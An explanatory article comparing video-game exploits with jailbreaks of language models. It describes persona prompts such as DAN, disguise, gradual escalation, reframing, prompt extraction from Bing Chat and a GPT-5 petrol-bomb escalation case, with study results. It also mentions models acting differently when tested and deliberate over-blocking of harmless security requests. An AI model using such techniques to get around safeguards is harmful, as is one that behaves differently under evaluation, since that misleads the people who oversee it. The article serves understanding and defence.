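# Why users find jailbreaks and exploits that testing before release missed

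## What counts as an exploit, and how products are tested before release

An exploit is a way of using a product as built to get a result its makers meant to prevent. People have looked for exploits in video games for about as long as video games have existed, and more recently in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers in both industries test their products before release, but users then find exploits that the tests missed, sometimes within hours.

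Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* is an ordinary example. The game was mostly complete when Nintendo delayed its release by more than a year to polish it, according to the VGC news item *Legend of Zelda*. On 12 May 2023, the day it came out, a Japanese player found a simple way to duplicate items that players normally have to gather (Press Start, 2023). Nintendo removed the known duplication methods in an update about two weeks later. Bailey reported in *New Zelda* that players had a new method two days after the update.

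Microsoft had a similar problem with Bing Chat, a search chatbot it announced on a Tuesday in February 2023 and at first opened only to a limited group of users. The next day, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got it to print its hidden instructions, which included an order not to disclose its code name, Sydney. By Friday Liu's prompt no longer worked, but Liu got the instructions again with a different method, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023).

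### Exploits, bugs and ordinary faults

A bug is an error in a program that makes it behave in a way its programmers didn't intend. Many exploits use a bug, as the Zelda duplication glitches did, but an exploit doesn't need one. PC Gamer described two cards in the card game *Magic: The Gathering* that each worked as printed but together could deal unlimited damage as early as the fourth turn. The publisher banned one of them.

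Most bugs are no use to anybody. The Nintendo update that removed the duplication glitches also fixed sound that played at extreme volume and a quest that some players could not finish. Players run into faults like these by accident and want them fixed. But some players wanted to keep the duplication glitches. In a poll by the fan site Nintendo Life, 36% of the 11,002 voters had switched off automatic updates to avoid the update, according to GGRecon's *Zelda fans are refusing to update Tears of the Kingdom*. Readers of a fan site who choose to vote are probably keener on glitches than the average player. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the least time, also kept the old version because they could finish faster on it. They were taking under an hour, against a record of almost 68 minutes on the updated version, according to Axios' *The race to speed through the newest Zelda hits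 some obstacles* (2023).

A tester who plays the game in the usual way has a fair chance of finding an ordinary fault that would annoy many customers, because such a fault is, almost by definition, somewhere many customers go. An exploit can be somewhere that players would find only by looking for it. Once one player finds it and posts a video, everyone else can use it too.

Because of the phrase "meant to prevent", the definition also depends on what the maker wants. In Nintendo's *Ask the Developer Vol. 9, The Legend of Zelda*, an interviewer asked the makers of *Tears of the Kingdom* whether they worried about players using the game's abilities against the developers' intentions. The director, Hidemaro Fujibayashi, was relaxed about it and hoped that players would surprise the team. A flying machine that nobody at Nintendo had imagined is therefore not an exploit, but a free supply of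 diamonds apparently is, since Nintendo removed it. Similarly, whether extracting a chatbot's instructions is an exploit depends on the company. Microsoft hid Bing Chat's instructions, while Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, publishes the equivalent text for its own models and does not try to stop users from extracting it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. It is the main kind of exploit that people look for in chatbots. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or hacking. Xander Davies, whose job at the UK government's AI Security Institute is to attack models, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies contrasts it with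 the one-off case in which a model produces something toxic, because a person attempting a harmful project needs accurate help over many exchanges, which a trick that works once will not supply.

Developers and attackers sometimes disagree about whether something is a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a case from June 2026, when a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 days after its release and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disagreements arise partly because developers deliberately block some harmless requests, for reasons explained below, and getting an answer to one of those achieves little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classifies these cases as minor jailbreaks.

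Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its own user or operator. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. Older articles use the term more loosely. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* recounts that the programmer Simon Willison coined it after Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed in September 2022 that a user could get a model to disregard its earlier instructions by telling it to. Ars Technica used the term in this looser sense for Liu's trick, which was a jailbreak by the definitions above.

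Both attacks work for related reasons. A language model processes a conversation as a single running document and continues it. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all arrive as words in that document, and nothing in the basic design marks which words are instructions and which are only content. Developers have to train the model to make that distinction, and training makes it likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it.

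### How a model comes to refuse

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. The innermost one is the model's own habit of refusing, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, set out the stages of development that produce it:

1. Developers collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter out some of the harmful material. Filtering is costly and makes mistakes, and the same virology paper can serve a vaccine laboratory or a poisoner.
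2. In pre-training they run the model through billions or trillions of examples. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge and no particular inclination to turn anyone down.
3. They then fine-tune it, first on demonstrations of good answers and afterwards on feedback. People rate the model's outputs, and the training process rewards the kind that they rate highly and penalises the kind that they do not. If raters prefer a refusal to a bomb recipe, refusals become more likely.
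4. In adversarial training, developers assemble jailbreaks and train the model to refuse those too.

Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it, so a model may not have been trained to resist a sufficiently new attack. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse. They also report that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in the training data, as one would expect if models learn to refuse from examples and do so less reliably when requests differ more from those examples.

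### Classifiers and the outer layers

Models still comply with some harmful requests after refusal training, so some developers add classifiers. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. If both are checked, an attacker has to get the request past the input classifier, get the model to comply, and get the answer past the output classifier.

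Anthropic based its first generation of classifiers on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules on what to allow and what to block. It generated artificial examples from the rules and trained the classifiers on them. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted class in the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, or about one attempt in 23.

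Classifiers also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused far too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version was about as robust on artificial tests, with only a 0.38% increase in refusals.

The balance is hardest to strike where a capability is dual use, meaning that it serves defenders and attackers alike. A company that scans its own code for weaknesses makes the same request as a burglar would. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorted requests about computer security into four classes:

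| Class of request | Example | What the classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system as part of a security test | Block, until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other available models can also find | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow |

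Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many low-risk requests, and calls this a safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, so an attacker who gets slightly past the line still lands among harmless material. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and said it knew this would frustrate users.

Some safeguards don't act on individual answers. Developers can limit who has access to a model. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Developers can also monitor past conversations for patterns of misuse and close the accounts involved. Combining layers of safeguards is called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against an infection, since none of them works every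 time. Layers protect best when they fail independently. If one trick defeats both the model and its classifiers, the second layer adds no protection against that trick.

### Testing a game before release

Pre-release testing is all the testing done before the public gets access, by the developer's staff or by invited outsiders. Game studios use roughly three kinds. In scripted quality assurance, testers work through a written list (start this quest, open that menu, save in the middle of a fight) and report whatever breaks. In play-testing, people play the game much as a customer would, while designers watch whether it is fun, fair and possible to finish. In a public beta, outside players get an unfinished version, or part of one, for a limited time. Betas are common for online games and rare for games like Zelda, whose makers don't want to give away the story.

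Testers know they cannot cover everything. Eiji Aonuma, the producer of *Tears of the Kingdom*, had played it from start to finish about 20 times while debugging and said there were combinations of objects even he did not know. He found something new while filming the demonstration video.

Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Magic*, was even more candid after it banned the card Nadu from a major tournament format in August 2024. The company wrote in *On Banning Nadu, Winged Wisdom in Modern* that its designers had played with many of the set's more open-ended cards as a group and in most cases "didn't conclude how to optimize them". Late changes to Nadu's text were partly to blame, according to MTG Rocks' *Wizards Admits Recently Banned MTG Card Was a Design Mistake* (2024), and a late change leaves testers little time with the version that customers will get. The same testing did catch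 other problems, including an unpleasant strategy around the card Amped Raptor, which the team redesigned after several smaller changes failed to remove the strategy. Outsiders hear little about problems caught before release, so testing looks less effective than it is.

### Testing a language model before release

Model developers begin with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Some measure whether a model has dangerous skills, such as helping with a cyberattack, and others count how often it complies with harmful requests. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models, but they are a poor guide to what an inventive person will try, because the questions do not change in response to the model. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

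Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. Experts in biology or computer security try to get real help with something harmful, and unlike a benchmark, they can change their approach when it fails. The results depend on who the testers are, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds they get. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a failure to find weaknesses as proof of low risk. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay was an early example. According to the company's own account, reprinted by Ethics Unwrapped, Microsoft had run user studies and stress tests on Tay, but a coordinated group of users turned it abusive within 24 hours.

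Testers also use automated attacks, in which a program, often another language model, writes thousands of prompts, keeps those that come closest to working and varies them. This produces far more attempts than a human team could make, but they tend to resemble whatever the program started from.

Government institutes now test some models as well. Davies's team in London has worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and with Anthropic on its classifiers. The team reported attacks to the companies and helped to fix them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic has promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security.

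Developers usually publish a summary of the results in a "system card", and the results can change the release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests do not certify that a model is unbreakable. Davies's team has jailbroken every model it has tried, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. So when users jailbreak a new chatbot, its developer already knew that jailbreaks existed, though it may not have known about that particular one.

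### Why testers might miss what users find

Three questions remain: what users find, why testers missed it, and whether the same thing happens in fields where failures can kill people. There are four competing explanations for why testers missed it.

One explanation is that users vastly outnumber testers and try more varied things, so someone happens upon an exploit that no small team would have thought of.

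Another emphasizes timing. The developer has to choose a defence and release it, and an attacker can then study that defence and keep adjusting until something works. Davies reports that the institute's attacks have grown more sophisticated every time the defenders made progress.

A less fatalistic view is that the gap reflects how much developers invest. Davies gives evidence for this view too, attributing the recent gains in robustness mainly to companies' targeted efforts and much less to smarter models.

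The last view is that testing continues after release. Developers release a product they know is imperfect, often to a small group first, and use what people do with it to find the remaining problems. Microsoft, for example, described Bing Chat's instructions as part of a list of controls that it kept adjusting "as more users interact with our technology".

These views can all be partly true, but they have different implications for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage. If too little investment explains most of the gap, an aircraft maker can close most of it by spending more on testing before release. But if the real testing happens after release, passengers will be exposed to flaws that nobody has found yet.

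## What players find in released games

Games are a good place to study missed exploits because players post what they find and developers often explain in public how they missed it. Players spotted one of the exploits below before the product went on sale, and took more than twenty years to find another.

### Legal rules that combine badly

Each card in *Magic: The Gathering* has its own small rule, and players choose which rules to combine. Felidar Guardian and Saheeli Rai, the pair mentioned earlier, show how a combination can go wrong. Saheeli Rai can make a temporary copy of a creature, normally once a turn. Felidar Guardian is a creature that, when it enters play, removes another card and immediately puts it back. The returned card counts as new, so its once-a-turn ability can be used again. A player can therefore use Saheeli to copy the Guardian, use the copy to reset Saheeli, and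 repeat this as often as they like before attacking with all the copies in the same turn.

Players spotted the combination before the Guardian went on sale in January 2017. Within hours of the card's preview, half a dozen players on the staff of Star City Games, a card retailer that also publishes strategy articles, were warning a colleague about it. The professional player Patrick Chapin was publishing decks built around it by 8 January. In *The Combo*, Chapin pointed out that it was nearly the same as an older pairing that used a card called Splinter Twin, and found the idea that Wizards of the Coast had missed it "actually disturbing".

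Wizards had missed the combination. MTGGoldfish's *Future Future League*, a commentary from early 2017, describes the company's testing at the time. A group of employees played with cards a couple of times a week, about a year before release, and a smaller team spent more time on testing. They tested each set for about six months. The staff noticed that Felidar Guardian could be part of a combination, but the one they wrote about used two Guardians, or a Guardian and a card that copies it. They were testing the set at about the time the company banned Splinter Twin from another format.

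MTGGoldfish's explanation is that the testers built enjoyable decks to see how the new cards played, while professionals look for the worst thing a card can do. This is an informed guess, because the site had only a few dozen published test decks to go on, but it fits the facts better than a shortage of testing time. If one expert sees the problem as soon as the card is public, six more months of friendly games might not have helped.

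The designers mostly explain the missed combinations as a matter of priorities. *Felidar Guardian Added to Standard Banned List* (Ullman, 2017) reprints a statement in which Aaron Forsythe, the senior design director at Wizards, conceded that the company should not let such combinations "get out the door" and promised to improve testing. Wizards also set up a dedicated testing group, Play Design. Its head, Dan Burdick, told the podcast host Tang (2017) that testing is one of the things that gets dropped when staff are busy with other work. He said the company had planned the group before most of that year's bans because it already knew about the problem.

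Wizards of the Coast also knew about the combination without knowing how much damage it would do. In the company's *April 24, 2017, Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2017), Forsythe declined to ban either card, since a new set was about to change the game and the company wanted more data. The new set came out on *Magic*'s online version that same day. Forsythe had expected the data to take a few weeks, but two days later decks with the combination made up about 40% of those with the best records in the online leagues, and Wizards banned the Guardian.

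Play Design did not end such misses. Hawley, who later led the team, explained in *Play Design Lessons Learned* that it redesigned Oko, Thief of Crowns, repeatedly late in the process and lost sight of how strong the card had become. Hawley called the 2019 card much stronger than intended. Nadu, the card that Wizards of the Coast banned in 2024, also went wrong after a late change. At a late review, colleagues worried about what one of its abilities would do in Commander, a popular casual format, so the lead designer removed the ability and wrote new text, which nobody playtested before the card shipped. The company acknowledged that as soon as it previewed Nadu, players saw that combining it with cards whose abilities are free to use could let a player draw an entire deck.

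In *The Nadu Situation*, *Magic*'s head designer, Mark Rosewater (2024), replied to players who thought that Wizards should test everything. Rosewater wrote that players need one minute to play with a set as much as the company can: "There are tens of millions of you and a handful of us." Rosewater gave no count of hours, so the minute is only an illustration. The difference in playing time explains some misses better than others. A few people reading Felidar Guardian's text were enough to find the combination. Nadu's combination was also easy to see, but the early decks that used it were clumsy. It took the best players in the world, preparing for a major tournament, to tune one until it won 59% of its matches there.

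Rosewater also argues that Wizards wants a set to keep tens of millions of people busy, and that if a small team could work it all out before release, the players would do so at once. On this view, a game deep enough to be fun will have some exploits that testers miss. Burdick made a similar point to Hipsters of the Coast (2017), calling the internal testers "just a microcosm" of what players would do. A game designer writing for Star City Games said that *Magic* had more design resources than any other game they had worked on, but doubted that any amount would be "adequate".

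Rosewater and MTGGoldfish disagree about late changes. MTGGoldfish listed ending most of them as its top remedy. Rosewater replied that the great majority of late changes improve the game, and that an earlier deadline would only leave fewer rounds to fix things. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they see the late changes that went wrong and not the ones that prevented a disaster. The designer of Nadu drew the more modest lesson that the team should fall back on a card it understands when it can't tell what a new text will do.

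### Positions that turn into instructions

*Super Mario World* came out in Japan in 1990. In its best-known exploit, the player makes the game show its closing credits from one of the first levels, by writing a short program into the console's memory while playing. Programmers call this arbitrary code execution, meaning that an outsider gets a machine to run instructions of the outsider's choosing. It works roughly like this:

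1. A console's memory is a long row of numbered boxes, each holding a number. Some of the numbers are instructions for the processor, and others are facts about the game, such as how far to the right each object is. A number that stands for a position can also be a valid instruction. Only the place where the processor looks for its next instruction decides which it is.
2. The player carries objects, mainly turtle shells, to exact spots in the level. The game records their horizontal positions in a table. The player has picked the spots so that the numbers in the table, read as instructions, spell out a tiny program.
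3. The player then gets Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides, to eat an enemy called a Chuck, which the programmers never provided for. The processor goes to the wrong part of memory for its next instruction and ends up at the table of positions.
4. The processor carries out the numbers it finds there. They change the setting that records what the game is currently doing from 20, for an ordinary level, to 28, which is part-way through the credits.

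The outline of these steps comes from freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015). The weakness resembles the one behind prompt injection.

Ordinary testing would probably not have found this. A tester who happened to feed Yoshi a Chuck would probably have seen the game freeze, and might well have reported it as a rare crash. Using the crash to reach the credits took detailed knowledge of the game's memory, which players built up together over years. Many of them used emulators, programs that imitate a console on a computer and let the player pause the game, inspect its memory and retry a single moment. *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014) presents a run that took complete control of the game, which the organisers of a speedrunning marathon showed live. The run lasts under two and a half minutes, and its listing gives 7,536 re-recordings, the number of times Masterjun went back to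 retry something.

Later players worked on doing it by hand. Jeffw356 found the jump to the credits and performed it on an emulator. In January 2015 SethBling did it on an original console and finished the game in five minutes and 59.6 seconds, as Hackaday (2015) reported. Soon afterwards Carlsagan42 got below two minutes. Players had once thought the trick nearly impossible for a human, according to Kotaku Australia, but by the start of 2018 SethBling had cut the time to under 55 seconds. Key (2018), in *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute*, explains that this version used four controllers, whose held-down buttons supplied the numbers. IgorOliveira666 (2025), in *Submission #9589*, used code execution to complete all 96 of the game's exits in under 57 minutes.

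The number of players is only part of the explanation in this case. Each player built on what the others had published and had better tools than any customer had in 1990, and the game could not be changed once it was on the cartridge.

### Goods from nothing

*EVE Online* is a space game in which all players share one world and one market. Its developer, CCP, let players build starbases, where a machine called a reactor took raw material from one storage unit and delivered something more valuable to another. The game's currency is the ISK.

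Once an hour, CCP's program went through each starbase's reactors in order, checking their supplies and updating a marker that recorded whether each reactor had been producing. If it had, another hour's goods were added to the store at the far end. To save computing time, the programmers had the program skip any reactor with nothing connected to its input, assuming that such a reactor could not be running. But a player could start a reactor properly and then disconnect its input. The program then skipped the reactor, the marker still showed it as producing, and the store received goods every hour without using any raw material. CCP fixed this by having the program check disconnected reactors too.

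In *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* (2008), CCP assumed that players could have used the exploit since the company introduced starbases in November 2004. CCP understood what was happening only in December 2008, after a player reported it. By then the exploit was running on 232 reactors, in starbases belonging to seven groups of players.

*War makes thieves and peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith, 2009) describes how the exploit affected prices. The exploiters concentrated on ferrogel and fermionic condensates, two scarce materials used in advanced ships. Both got cheaper during 2008 as the largest operations started up. CCP put the exploit's share of the ferrogel market at roughly 35%, according to Engadget (2008). When the news broke, the prices of both materials jumped, and condensates reached a record. The price of the Deimos, a popular cruiser, rose from about 85 million ISK to about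 95 million.

Some of that jump was speculation, because prices rose before manufacturers could have felt the loss of supply. The comparison with other goods is more convincing, since the price of a missile launcher that used neither material rose only a little in December and soon fell back. The economy as a whole changed little. CCP valued the output of the reactors it found at 6.7 trillion ISK, about 0.7% of a year's trade on the market, and thought the exploiters might have made as much as 12 trillion in all.

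Players had reported the fault to CCP twice in 2005 and once in 2007. One of the 2005 reports led to a bug report, which CCP's testers closed because they could not reproduce the problem. The 2007 report was filed under exploits, but staff treated it as one customer's technical problem. Trade in both materials had been growing for years, so the extra supply did not stand out in the market data. CCP mishandled the reports, and more play-testing before release would not have fixed that.

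### An epidemic among players

Some exploits only work when many players are present. In September 2005, Blizzard Entertainment added a new dungeon to *World of Warcraft*, an online fantasy game then less than a year old. The dungeon's final monster could infect players with Corrupted Blood, a disease that drained their health and spread to anyone nearby. Blizzard meant the disease to stay inside the dungeon, but some players had animal companions they could send away and call back later. A companion sent away while infected was still infected when it returned, and players called theirs back in crowded cities.

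Experienced characters could survive the disease, but it killed weaker ones almost at once. Computer-controlled shopkeepers caught it without dying and passed it to their customers. Some players tried to heal others and some fled to the countryside. Others exploited the accident by carrying the disease into cities on purpose. Blizzard asked players to keep apart, with little success, and ended the outbreak by restarting servers and changing how the disease worked. Epidemiologists later took an interest in the episode because it involved real people's choices, which are hard to model.

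The outbreak began within hours of the dungeon's opening. A test group fighting the monster would have seen the disease work as Blizzard intended. Testers would have needed an infected companion, a busy city and many people with different ideas about what to do next to see the problem.

### Motives and harm

What players want from an exploit strongly affects how soon the developer hears about it. Speedrunners want fast times and credit for finding new tricks, so they publish. The *EVE* exploiters kept their method within their own groups. Two of the seven groups, including the one with the largest operation, sold the proceeds for real money, two put nearly everything back into expanding, and three moved the wealth to their own characters. Tournament players may hide a strong deck until the event, but then they have to play it in public.

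Players also find many exploits out of curiosity. Masterjun was not aiming for speed in his run. Digital Trends reported that SethBling later programmed a complete second game inside *Super Mario World* using only a cartridge, a console and a controller. Burdick, whose job was to stop people breaking *Magic*, told Tang that the chance to subvert its rules was part of why Burdick considered it the greatest game ever made.

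Exploits like SethBling's harm nobody. The player owns the cartridge, there is no opponent, and speedrunning sites list runs that use code execution separately, so they don't compete with ordinary runs. Duplicating diamonds in *Zelda* usually harms nobody either.

An exploit becomes harmful when other people are playing too. Losing to an endless loop on the fourth turn can spoil a *Magic* player's evening, and Nadu's long turns could hold up a whole tournament. Burdick worried more that an exploit can leave only two things worth doing in a game designed with eighty. In *EVE*, honest producers had to compete with sellers who had almost no costs, although anyone buying a ship in the autumn of 2008 got it cheaply. CCP permanently banned the players directly involved and had closed 134 accounts in all by February 2009.

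### Characters that run on language models

In the cases so far, players could only use moves the game allowed. A character that runs on a language model accepts any sentence a player can think of and generates a new reply each time, so testers have no fixed list of replies to check.

Epic Games added an AI-driven Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, its online shooting game, on 16 May 2025. Players could talk aloud to him, and a Google model composed his answers, which they heard in an artificial version of the voice of James Earl Jones, the late actor who had voiced the part. Within hours players had Vader swearing, and recordings spread quickly. The jailbreak was narrow and gave nobody an advantage in the game, and Epic said it had a fix in place within 30 minutes. The incident was still embarrassing because *Fortnite* has many young players and the voice belonged to a famous actor whose family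 had agreed to its use.

*Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial-arts game released worldwide in November 2025, used chatbots to play some of its minor characters. Players could befriend these characters by typing to them, and earned small rewards for doing so. They soon discovered that if they told a character that a problem was solved or that some event had taken place, it would often act as if this were true and become their friend, even though they had done nothing in the game. Other players steered the characters into absurd romances for the fun of posting the results.

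These exploits took far less skill than the Mario one. Players only had to say odd things to a character and see how it responded, without knowing anything about memory or card rules. The stakes were low because the characters controlled so little. Vader could say something offensive, and a villager could hand out a small reward.

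## What users find in released language models

Users can get far more out of a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT than out of a character in a game. It can write software and explain chemistry, so a user who jailbreaks it may get something its developer badly wants to withhold. Users have been finding exploits in chatbots since at least 2016. Their methods are of a few kinds, and people still use most of them, often in combination.

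### Teaching a chatbot abuse

Microsoft built its Twitter chatbot Tay to pick up language from the people who talked to it, and in 2016 some of them set out to teach it racism. Tay would also repeat a message on request, so anyone could make it post something vile. Microsoft admitted overlooking a weakness but didn't describe it in detail, so outsiders can't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it had just repeated.

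This kind of exploit has mostly died out. Developers now usually finish training a model before release, and the model doesn't keep learning from its users' conversations, so a crowd can no longer spoil a chatbot for other users just by chatting with it.

### Extracting hidden instructions

In February 2023, Kevin Liu got Bing Chat to print its instructions. This is one of the better-confirmed exploits because Liu got them by two different methods and Microsoft acknowledged the instructions. One screenshot would have proved little, since a language model can make up plausible instructions about as easily as it can print the real ones. The text did little harm by itself, but it showed users which rules the chatbot had been given, and that helps anyone planning to break them.

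### Personas

In a persona jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character who isn't bound by the developer's rules. The best-known character is DAN, short for "do anything now", and ChatGPT users were sharing DAN prompts by January 2023. In early versions, users mostly described DAN and insisted that DAN had no rules. Later versions were about twice as long and added false claims of special access and orders never to refuse.

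Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts for *Do Anything Now* that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, mostly on Reddit, Discord and websites for swapping prompts. The researchers counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, most of which users of those sites had marked as such. They grouped the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families, which they called "communities". Nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. The original DAN family appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, reached other forums about a month later and stopped spreading after October.

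The researchers then tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the 11 largest families, on six models. They combined each prompt with 390 questions about activities that OpenAI's usage policy forbade and asked every question five times. An answer counted as a success only if it fulfilled the request, so a general description of malicious software counted as a failure.

GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, gave a forbidden answer 5.3% of the time when asked plainly about illegal activities. Adding a jailbreak prompt raised this to 51.7% on average, and the most effective prompt worked every time. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, across all kinds of question.

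The overall averages overstate the effect of jailbreaks, because models answered many of the questions without one. The forbidden subjects included political lobbying and legal advice, and GPT-3.5 answered 97% of the lobbying questions when asked directly. Dolly, a free model trained without human feedback, answered 86% of all the questions without a jailbreak.

As for how long the prompts lasted, the oldest of the five most effective ones had been online for more than 240 days. That is weak evidence that it worked for 240 days, since a website can go on displaying a prompt long after it has stopped working. Shen and colleagues got better evidence by trying the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

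| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Average success of the 55 prompts | Success of the best prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The popular prompts still worked after one update but mostly failed after the next. The November version refused to do simple sums when an old jailbreak prompt accompanied the request. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The first column of figures fits this, since the model was no stricter about forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the best prompt, its success rate rose back to 85.7%. They usually needed fewer than ten attempts to find a rewording that worked better than the original.

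These figures are now out of date. The three add-on filters that the researchers tried in 2023 lowered the average jailbreak success rate by 2 to 9 percentage points, while Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped nearly all jailbreaks in the company's own tests. The tests differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. For some kinds of harmful request, the AI Security Institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

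Copying a famous jailbreak prompt from the internet is less likely to work than it used to be. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, took most of their techniques from public sources but rewrote them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of anything popular. The ideas behind the prompts have lasted better, and personas were still among the techniques they used.

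### Disguise, escalation and reframing

Some users disguise a request by writing it in a code, altering its spelling, putting it in an image, or translating it into a rare language. Refusal training tends to cover these forms less well, and a classifier may miss them too.

Gradual escalation spreads a harmful request over several messages. The user starts with a harmless subject, such as a story or a piece of history, and asks for a little more detail each time, so no single message has to look alarming. A benchmark of single questions can't detect this weakness, however many questions it has.

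Reframing makes a forbidden task look like an ordinary one. Security work is easy to reframe because so much of it can serve both defense and attack. In the test that led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused to review code for security problems but agreed to fix the code. The security expert Katie Moussouris, whom the programmer Simon Willison quoted, thought this was not a bypass and that the model was doing its job.

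### A car for a dollar

In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, found that its sales chatbot ran on ChatGPT and would respond to requests unrelated to cars, such as writing computer code. One customer got it to agree with anything a customer said and describe its answers as legally binding, and then to accept one dollar for a large new Chevrolet. The dealer didn't honour the deal, and the chatbot soon disappeared from the site.

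OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but asking for a cheap car isn't dangerous. Only the dealer knew what its chatbot should never agree to, and a car dealer is unlikely to employ anyone to attack its website before launch. The exploit was harmless mainly because the chatbot could only produce text. If the dealer had connected it to a system that issued contracts, the dealer might have lost money.

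### The launch of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a new kind of safety training, which taught the model to give as much help as it safely could instead of either answering fully or refusing. The company's staff and outside testers had spent about 5,000 hours on red teaming. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*.

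The security companies NeuralTrust and Tenable both reported getting instructions for a petrol bomb from GPT-5 by escalating their requests gradually. NeuralTrust did this through a story in three messages, and Tenable through questions about history in four. A third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and found that simple disguises for harmful requests worked. It scored the model 13.6% for safety with no standing safety instructions and 57.1% after adding some basic ones. Few businesses would put the model in front of customers without any such instructions.

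These are the companies' own claims, and all three sell security products or services. The claims are believable, partly because they are modest. A petrol bomb is a crude weapon that many books and websites describe, and a few successful conversations about one don't amount to a universal jailbreak. OpenAI didn't dispute the claims in its reply to SC Media, and said it was continually improving its safeguards.

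It is less clear that OpenAI's testers missed anything. Tenable's technique resembled a known one, and NeuralTrust used a method it had already named. OpenAI's published results for GPT-5 on an academic jailbreak benchmark were about level with those for two of its older models, so the company had little reason to expect jailbreaks to stop. The testers may have known that gradual escalation sometimes worked. They could have found that weakness with one successful attempt, but removing it would mean changing how the model responds to many conversations that nobody has had yet.

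Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator had already been breaking nearly every major OpenAI release within hours or days for about a year and a half. Pliny used much the same basic approach on the new models as on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

### Releases in 2026

By 2026 the differences between companies had become large. Timm and colleagues work with FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers. In July they combined 67 simple techniques, including personas, disguises and appeals to false authority. A program generated 1,000 random combinations, and experts guided the choice of another 500. The researchers tried them on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They called a combination universal if it worked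 more than 75% of the time in at least one of these domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok. The researchers estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was no more resistant than Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

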